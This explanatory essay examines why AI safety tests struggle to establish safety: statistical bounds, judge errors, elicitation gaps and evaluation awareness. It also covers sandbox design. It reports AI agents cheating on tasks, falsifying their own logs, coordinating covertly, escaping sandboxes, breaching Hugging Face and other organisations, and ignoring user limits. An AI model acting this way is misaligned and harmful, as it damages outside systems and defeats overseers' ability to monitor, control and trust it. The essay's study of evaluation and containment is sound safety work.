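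Fifty conversations are plenty to show that a model is dangerous under these conditions, as DeepSeek-R1's lower limit of 72% illustrates, but far too few to show that a model is safe. In two other versions of the cybercrime test, Nova Premier's median interval was 0–7.1%, which is what 50 conversations without a failure produce. The upper end is higher than the 5.8% that the rule for a clean test gives, because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a sample without failures always gives a lower limit of zero.

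Wang and colleagues call these intervals certificates, but they are statistical statements about conversations sampled by this method and scored by this judge. Each figure is also a median, so the rates were higher for some requests. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova's low rates largely to built-in filters that block unsafe content. Amazon, which makes Nova, helped fund the research.

Asking the questions one at a time would have suggested a lower failure rate. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit exceeded the failure rate for single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 combinations of request and version. It exceeded the rate for fixed five-question conversations by that much in only 22, so most of the difference came from using a conversation instead of single questions.

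### Whether adaptive testing escapes the limit

A skilled tester reads each reply and changes her approach instead of following a fixed list, so she may find in 20 prompts a failure that 20,000 random ones would miss. It seems wrong to apply the same limit to what skilled and random testing can show about rare failures.

Kaur agrees that adaptive testing can be much more efficient, as the example of 0.9 against 0.1 shows. The limit still applies, but to campaigns instead of prompts. A tester who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. An independent second trial must start again with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first. After ten clean campaigns, the 95% upper limit on a campaign's chance of success is 26%. Ten clean campaigns may still be strong evidence of safety, but only if the testers know how often such campaigns succeed against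 unsafe models.

This answers the objection for people who probe a model from outside. Kaur leaves open whether an adaptive method could need fewer trials than the formula's 1/*p*, and says that demonstrating this for rare harms would move the boundary.

*Importance sampling* might make it possible to estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 samples and the altered one does so once in 10. If each harmful reply is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples, the altered model gives about 50 harmful replies, which count as 0.05 failures. Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. A direct test would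 need about 30,000 samples with no harmful replies to set an upper limit of one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it estimates the rate for one prompt at a time. It can also underestimate the rate if the altered model fails in different ways from the original, because it may then never sample the original's failures. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per prompt, too few to confirm rates much below one in 10,000.

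Another approach, *splitting*, could in principle make the number of samples needed grow more slowly than 1/*p*. If a one-in-a-million failure happens through six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, a tester can run 1,000 samples, keep those that pass the first stage, continue from them with 1,000 new samples, and repeat this for each remaining stage. That takes about 6,000 samples instead of millions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts such a method from physics, though it notes that the method is difficult to apply directly because text is discrete. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, shift samples towards unfinished replies that look more likely to end in failure, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling.

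These results don't contradict Kaur's theorems, which assume independent trials at a fixed rate. The practical conclusion, that affordable testing can't assess rare harms, looks less secure for single replies from a model whose internals the tester can use, but it holds up better for agents. Splitting needs some sign of progress towards the failure, and when an agent leaks private code, there may be no sign until it opens the connection. The tester would also have to restore every file and tool to its earlier state each time she restarted a task partway through.

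Kaur also argues that adaptive testing may run into a tighter limit instead of escaping the existing one. Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation, such as refusing everything suspicious. All its replies then reflect that policy, so however many the testers collect, they can learn no more about the model's safety than the policy reveals. Kaur does not present this as a proof, and it depends on the model recognising the test. If the model does, the success rate that testers measured on their reference model will also be too high for the model they are testing, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

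## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

To apply a test result to everyday use, an evaluator has to answer four questions, and running more trials does not help with any of them:

- Does the score measure the property it is named after?
- Did the testers bring out everything the model can do?
- Do the test inputs resemble the inputs in use?
- Does the model behave the same way when it can tell that it is in a test?

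### What the score measures

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a score measures the property it is named after. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a rule that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two evaluators would get the same count, but the count lacks construct validity because it has nothing to do with safety.

Their main concern is comparisons of attack success rates, which developers and researchers use to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. A comparison of two rates is sound if the underlying probabilities are comparable (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (*measurement validity*).

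Huang and colleagues reported that a new attack on the model Llama 2 succeeded for 89% of requests and an established one for only 31%, but they measured the two attacks differently. For the new attack, they generated 392 replies to each request and scored the one that looked most harmful, while for the established attack they scored a single reply. The difference in success rates may therefore come largely from the number of tries.

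A test can lack measurement validity because its "harmful" prompts are harmless. One widely cited set of 160 prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It also includes ten prompts about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered.

Errors by the judge, the person or program that scores the replies, also distort the rate. Let *α* be the true rate of harmful replies, *t* the fraction of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* the fraction of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average,

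measured rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

In one of their examples, two models both give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% for the first model, while *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. An evaluator who knows *t* and *f* can solve the equation for *α* and recover the true 50% in both cases. The correction works less well for rare harms. If *α* is 0.1% and *f* is 1%, more than nine in ten flags are false, and a small error in estimating *f* can make the corrected rate badly wrong.

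### Three results from one set of test runs

In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent framework. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

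| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Completing tasks within the rules |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Results when the model did not cheat |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Getting a passing score by any means |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is far outside the test's range. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

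How to score cheating depends on the decision being made. A manager who wants to give the model unsupervised work should count cheating as failure, because the work is not done. That rule may understate the model's capability, though, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. To judge capability, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, but METR reports that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions.

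Evaluators can partly repair such a test by fixing the bugs and reporting the cheating rate next to the score. These rates differ enough between models to affect comparisons. The start-up Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Outsiders can also audit the tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating of this kind.

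### Whether the testers tried hard enough

An *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do if people put more effort into using it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of effort that can increase harmful capability, including practice with the model, better tools, more computing time and further training.

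Simply repeating a prompt can draw out harmful replies. When researchers put the 160 prompts to a small version of Llama 2 once each, a judge scored 31% of the replies as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues requested 50 replies to each prompt, using no attack but choosing a setting that makes replies more varied. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply was harmful. The best specialised attack in the earlier study reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but asking once would have missed most of what a patient user could obtain.

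When a model doesn't show a capability in a test, evaluators can conclude only that the effort they made was not enough to elicit it. They therefore need time, and they often get little. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

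More time and access would help evaluators, and OpenAI has begun to offer both. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announces on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Evaluators can also repeat a test with more effort each time. If the score is still rising when time runs out, the test has not found the model's limit.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose trials in which some people attempt a task with the model, others attempt it with only ordinary tools such as web search, and the model attempts it alone. The *uplift* is the first group's performance divided by the second's, so a value of 5 means people did five times as well with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. Such a trial measures what real users can achieve with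 a model, but volunteers may achieve less than a determined group that works on the problem for months.

### Whether the test covers the situations that arise in use

The harm rate in use is an average over many kinds of situation, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose the software company's coding agent tries to contact an unapproved address in 0.1% of routine tasks, but in 5% of tasks where a package it needs is missing from the registry. If 1% of the test tasks have a missing package, the measured rate will be about 0.15%. If 20% of real tasks have one, the rate in use will be about 1.1%, seven times as high. The company can correct for this by recording which tasks had a missing package and reweighting the results, but this works only for situations that occurred in the test.

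OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports unwanted behaviour that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The behaviour appeared when OpenAI gave a limited number of internal users monitored access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published its results on a public site, although its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel.

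A long run has more steps at which something can go wrong, and it creates situations that a short test never reaches, such as the tenth attempt after nine refusals. OpenAI also found that a sequence of steps could lead to an outcome nobody would approve even though each step looked acceptable, so checking one action at a time was not enough.

OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

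This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no counts for the replay and notes that the model did not always attempt the same actions. One of the misses it rated low-severity was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason, which an outside assessor might have rated higher. The new tests also look for failures that OpenAI already knows about. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it recommends starting with limited, monitored use. This gives evaluators real inputs, but they will discover some failures only after they have happened.

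An *adversarial audit*, in which AI agents search for failures, can find situations that nobody thought to include in a fixed test. But as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports, the audit's results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often the failures occur in use.

Evaluators cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out the most dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon, so they use a safer *proxy task*. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on the proxy predict results on similar safe tasks, for example by requiring the proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation. That is a modest requirement for such a serious harm, and evaluators must still assume that the proxy also predicts results on the dangerous task.

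### Whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test

Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural evaluations.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published newer measurements in November 2026, which Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

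All six models in this study respected the warnings less often in tests than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better in tests. What the models guessed about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

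Recognition can therefore push a result in either direction, and an evaluator cannot allow for it just by adding a safety margin. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, those runs provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model passes 300 trials but recognises 80% of them as tests. Only 60 trials are then informative, and the 95% upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.99% to 4.9%. This limit assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If it mostly recognises the ones that involve serious harm, the remaining 60 trials will mostly involve minor matters.

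In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which used readings of the model's internal state to detect awareness of being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, these readings linked that awareness to a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives little indication of how those choices changed, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

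One direct remedy is to measure how behaviour differs between tests and use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This requires records of real use, which do not exist for a model nobody has used yet and may include no examples of a rare catastrophe. Developers can also make tests more realistic, but OpenAI warns that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

### Claims that a model has no hidden objective

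Laws and guidelines on AI increasingly call for evidence about serious risks. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during a test produces the same results as a model without one. Kaur's likelihood ratio for a clean result is then 1, however large the test is.

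This conclusion is exact only if the model conceals its objective perfectly. If models with a hidden objective revealed it in one run out of 1,000, 3,000 clean runs would be strong evidence that a model has none. But nobody can measure how often a model reveals a hidden objective until someone has caught it doing so.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that tests can show that a model has a capability or is robust to specified inputs. They object only to claims that a model lacks hidden objectives or does not deceive.

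They also examined 21 laws, codes and guidelines for what they call the *audit gap*, the difference between the access to a model that the accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators can get. They report that every instrument had a gap on at least one claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to having none, because it mostly asks for tests of robustness and bias that others can rerun. California's SB-53, which requires developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, had one of the largest gaps.

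Seth and Sankarapu's argument about concealment is stronger than their inventory of 21 instruments. SB-53 accepts test results and documents, which outside evaluators can often obtain already, so by the paper's own definition it should have little or no gap. They rate the gap as large because such evidence could not rule out hidden objectives. But they infer that requirement from what they think the law presupposes. The only explicit demands they list are reports and incident disclosures. They checked four of the instruments against the legal text and acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement.

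To fix this, they propose letting outside evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise a property such as deception from the numbers inside the network. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of the flags would still be false alarms. Researchers also have to train a probe on known deception, and deception in a new model may look different inside the network.

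Seth and Sankarapu would therefore also require evaluators to alter parts of the network to see whether its behaviour changes, and to compare the model before and after its safety training. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their method is that it could produce new fragile claims that look more scientific. If a trial of the method fails, they want governments to ask for narrower claims.

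### How much weight test results can bear

AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, nevertheless considers evaluation results some of the best evidence about the safety of AI models.

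These positions are compatible, since a test that cannot ensure good behaviour everywhere can still support a narrow claim. The software company might report that its agent, with a named model and set of tools, completed 3,000 tasks drawn at random from last month's work without trying to contact an unapproved address. The company can score the tasks from a network log, and because the claim is about ordinary behaviour, it does not have to find the limit of what the agent can do. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such attempts is 0.1%. To apply that limit to next month, the company still has to assume that the work will be similar and that the agent does not behave differently because it recognises a test.

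Researchers disagree about hidden goals. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting. But he also sees "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks to serve some very long-term goal. Seth and Sankarapu think tests cannot support this kind of claim.

METR's reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol gives Mallen some support. The model's cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring detected other misbehaviour, which METR takes as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. That inference assumes that a model would be no better at hiding a long-term goal than at hiding its cheating. METR does not expect the reassurance to last, and may become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

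## Sandboxes as barriers and as test environments

Even if tests cannot show what a model is trying to achieve, its operator can limit what it can affect. A sandbox does this by restricting the files, programs and network addresses that a running program can reach. Evaluators also use "sandbox" to mean the environment where they observe a system, and one sandbox often has to serve both purposes. It should then let as little through as possible while still resembling the setting where people will use the system.

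### Layers of isolation

Two old principles of computer security guide the design of barriers. *Least privilege* means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. *Complete mediation* means checking every access against those permissions. Under least privilege, the software company's coding agent would get access to one project and a connection to a package server, but no passwords for other systems. Complete mediation would require checking even the connections that a build script opens. Complete mediation is the operating system's counterpart of effect exclusivity, the assumption in Moon and Varshney's proof that every outside effect passes through one interface.

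Engineers can enforce such limits at several levels. An operating system can restrict a single process, or running program. A container groups several processes and gives them their own view of files and the network. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Physical separation means using a computer with no connection to any other.

| Layer | What it stops | What it still trusts |
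|---|---|---|
| Process restriction | Reading other programs' memory; opening files or connections that the rules forbid | The kernel, which all programs on the machine share, and the rules themselves |
| Container | Seeing or changing files and processes outside the group | The same shared kernel, and the software that sets up containers |
| Virtual machine | Reaching the host computer, even after taking over the simulated one | The hypervisor, its simulated devices and the shared processor |
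| Physical separation | Effects that travel through a shared computer or network | The hardware, and the people and storage devices that carry data in and out |

A kernel bug such as Copy Fail can defeat both of the first two layers, because processes and containers share the host's kernel. In a virtual machine, the same bug would give a program control of only that machine's kernel, and the program would need another flaw, in the hypervisor, to escape. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) adds that containers also depend on how the host is configured and where their contents came from. A verified kernel such as seL4 would reduce the risk from kernel bugs, but not the risks from the host's configuration or the container's contents.

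A program in a virtual machine that isolates it well from the host can still send data to any service that the network rules allow, so each of those services becomes part of the barrier. If one of them is a package server with its own internet connection, for example, the program's isolation from the internet depends on how secure that server is.

An operator can set all these limits without knowing why a program might test them. A blocked connection stays blocked whether the request comes from a faulty build script or from a model with a hidden goal. But the limits hold only if the barrier is built and configured as described, and a more capable model may find a flaw that earlier models could not. More runs also make an escape more likely. If each run had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, 20,000 independent runs would have an 86% chance of producing at least one escape.

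### The sandbox as an experiment

Singh and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu's European research arm, treat a sandbox as an experiment built around a system. They define it as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolating the system, monitoring it, intervening and preserving evidence. They describe it by eight components, *S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*), and illustrate them with a warehouse robot. For the coding agent, the components might be:

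| Component | Meaning | In a test of the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | System under test | The model, framework and tools, in named versions |
| *E* | Model of the environment | A copy of the project and a server with some packages |
| *B* | Boundary | The virtual machine and its network rules |
| *C* | Conditions the tester can vary | Tasks, missing packages, hostile instructions hidden in files |
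| *M* | Monitoring | Logs of commands, file access and network traffic |
| *I* | Means of intervention | A switch that ends the run and cuts the network |
| *A* | Preserved evidence | The logs, versions, settings and results |
| *R* | Residual risk | Unknown flaws in the boundary; situations nobody tested |

An experiment in *S* directly supports only a claim about *S*, such as "the agent contacted no unapproved address in these 500 tasks". To extend the claim to deployment, the company has to assume that the test resembles real use and that the logs record every relevant event.

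Singh and colleagues grade the support for a deployment claim on 15 dimensions, which include containment, observability, reproducibility, attack testing and evidence that results transfer to real use. Each grade is strong, moderate, weak or absent, and where the public evidence is insufficient they treat the dimension as absent. A dimension is necessary to a claim if its failure alone would invalidate the argument. Their *weakest-link rule* caps a claim *D* at the lowest grade among its necessary dimensions:

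*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every *d* in Rel(*D*)

Here Rel(*D*) is the set of necessary dimensions and *e*(*d*) is the grade of dimension *d*.

One of their worked examples is an agent that scores well on WebArena, a set of copied web applications, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools that keep track of earlier actions. Someone might conclude that the agent can safely use people's real accounts. The grades could be:

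- strong for observability and reproducibility, if the testers keep complete records and fixed versions;
- weak for attack testing and for transfer of consequences, if the tests include no hostile instructions hidden in web pages and no actions that are impossible to undo;
- absent for containment, because nothing in the tests shows that permission checks would limit the agent's power over a real account.

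The cap on the claim is therefore "absent". Running ten times as many tasks would not change it. If the testers tried the permission checks on real accounts and earned a strong grade for containment, the cap would rise only to "weak", and it would stay there until both attack testing and transfer improved. The original tests do support the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with these simulated tools.

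The rule helps assessors choose the next experiment and prevents a large volume of easy evidence from hiding a gap. It limits what they can conclude but does not give a probability of safety. A claim with one weak dimension gets the same cap as a claim with six. The result depends on which dimensions the assessor considers necessary. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice and forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but they acknowledge that assessors must still use judgement where no standard settles the matter. Their examples apply the rule to published tools and report no new experiments.

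They distinguish two ways a sandbox can fail. In a *containment breach*, harm gets out. In *evidentiary corruption*, something changes the environment, the monitoring or the records so that the evidence looks stronger than it is. Under the weakest-link rule, corrupted evidence inflates a claim only if it conceals all of the lowest grades. For instance, a forged log of successful tasks would not inflate the claim about real accounts if the reviewer noticed that the evidence on containment was missing.

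### Isolation against realism

Removing the coding agent's network access is the easiest way to make a test safe. But the agent's real work includes fetching packages, and the company most wants to know what the agent does with a connection. A test without a network can show whether the agent tries to send private code to an outside address, but not whether it would send the code if it were connected.

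Isolation can also change an agent's behaviour by making its task impossible, which gives the agent a strong reason to test the sandbox's boundary. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online, but the agent's sandbox had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent reasoned at length, then tried and failed to gain internet access.

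Giving a model internet access during a test carries its own risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 an internet connection during a security test. In August it reported that the model had taken several unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Many tests use a compromise, such as an internal server that supplies packages, or a simulation in which another language model makes up the result of every action. The simulation cannot harm an outside system, but a capable model may notice that the results are invented. Testers also often switch off the safeguards in customers' versions to measure what the model can do without them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual framework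 and instructions. Results from a model tested without its usual setup are therefore evidence about capability, but a poor estimate of how often customers will see the behaviour.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Agents in the test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

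In these tests, an internal server supplied software packages so that OpenAI's containers would not have to contact public registries. The server had its own internet connection and contained previously unknown flaws. It also connected the agents to one another, because they all shared it. OpenAI had believed that the containers had no direct internet access and that agents on separate tasks could not communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox.

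The breach followed several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet when it should not have been able to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July.
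- On 8 July, agents again had internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI, which operated the sandbox. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found that its agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI writes that some of its staff had seen the communication between agents in May, but that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how significant it was.

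The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Their findings also show that the test's results had become unreliable. Evaluators usually treat separate runs as independent trials, but these agents shared discoveries and divided up work, so one agent's success depended on the work of others. Agents also investigated how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsified parts. Many agents had obtained correct answers without solving the task, and OpenAI's scoring did not check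 how an agent had found its answer. A high score could therefore have meant that the model was good at the task or that it had found a shortcut. This is evidentiary corruption in Singh and colleagues' sense, and it happened together with a containment breach.

Impossible tasks again played a large part. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board.

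The independent review has limits. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the dates of the earlier warnings come from OpenAI's own report, which the reviewers had not seen before publication and did not check. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

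OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed the package server from the research environment and required these workloads to run in small virtual machines. At first it blocked all their outgoing traffic. High-risk workloads now have two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure, so a single failure should not open a path to the internet.

OpenAI also extended the monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests, to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might well have stopped the run in June. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but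 OpenAI tested the monitors on a known incident after using hindsight to make them better at finding this kind of behaviour.

### The test environments that were open to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

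All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic and Irregular believed the environments were sealed, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, an internet connection was open, and Claude did not have to defeat any barrier to use it.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so the developer, the tester and the victims were unaware of it for about three months.

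In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that this review had missed a set of transcripts from environments that were also open. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged, and found no further case of similar severity.

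The count of 141,006 runs gives the size of the search but is weak evidence of how often a sandbox fails. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. BTW Media, a news site, warns against calculating a failure rate this way because the runs differed in model, task, configuration and date. The runs are also not independent. All the known incidents came from one partner's environments and had the same kind of cause, and four of the six runs were attempts at a single task.

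Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it said, based on the reasoning the models wrote during the runs, that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic calls that claim too strong. When researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through its run and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

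Anthropic's attempt to reproduce the events shows how hard it is to study this behaviour safely. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the experiment cannot establish what they would do on the real internet, and Anthropic is cautious about inferring this.

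Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external security tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules for its partners:

- Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and by default allow no outside connection except to the model itself.
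- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim about the environment that may be false.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

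Anthropic has also built a monitor for its own tests that can block an action before it takes effect. In trials on the incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reads transcripts after a run and uses the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that accepts the model's own account of events is not an independent layer. A log of network traffic would have shown the connection to a real address regardless of what the model wrote.

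### Whether better configuration would have been enough

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the Irregular environments had been isolated as intended, and this is almost certainly right. Trying to reach an outside address before each run takes seconds and would probably have revealed the mistake.

OpenAI's breach is harder to attribute to configuration. Poor choices contributed, such as letting many workloads share one server and leaving the monitors off. But OpenAI had validated the sandbox, and an unknown flaw cannot be deliberately fixed through configuration. After OpenAI rebuilt the server and closed the known routes, agents regained internet access within two days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more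 capable.

This evidence is a strong reason not to rely on a complicated barrier that its operator tests once and then leaves in place, but a much weaker reason not to rely on a simple one. Fixes to individual flaws in the package server held for two days, whereas removing the server meant that no further flaw in it could help an agent escape. The software company could do something similar by copying the packages its agent usually needs into the virtual machine and cutting the network connection. The test would be less realistic, since the agent could no longer request anything outside the copy, but the barrier would have far fewer parts for a capable model to attack.

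Counts of incidents do not establish how well simple barriers hold. METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from test environments, falsified results and actions users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the two companies' incidents were not isolated, but the total mixes different kinds of failure and leaves out the sandboxes that worked. Anthropic's scan of its recent internal evaluations is a little more informative. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside resources, though it did find various configuration mistakes that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

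Both companies now use their own models to search for weaknesses in their sandboxes. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but like any evaluation, it covers only the model tested and the effort made. A more capable model may get through the same barrier, so the operator has to repeat the test for each new model and whenever the configuration changes.

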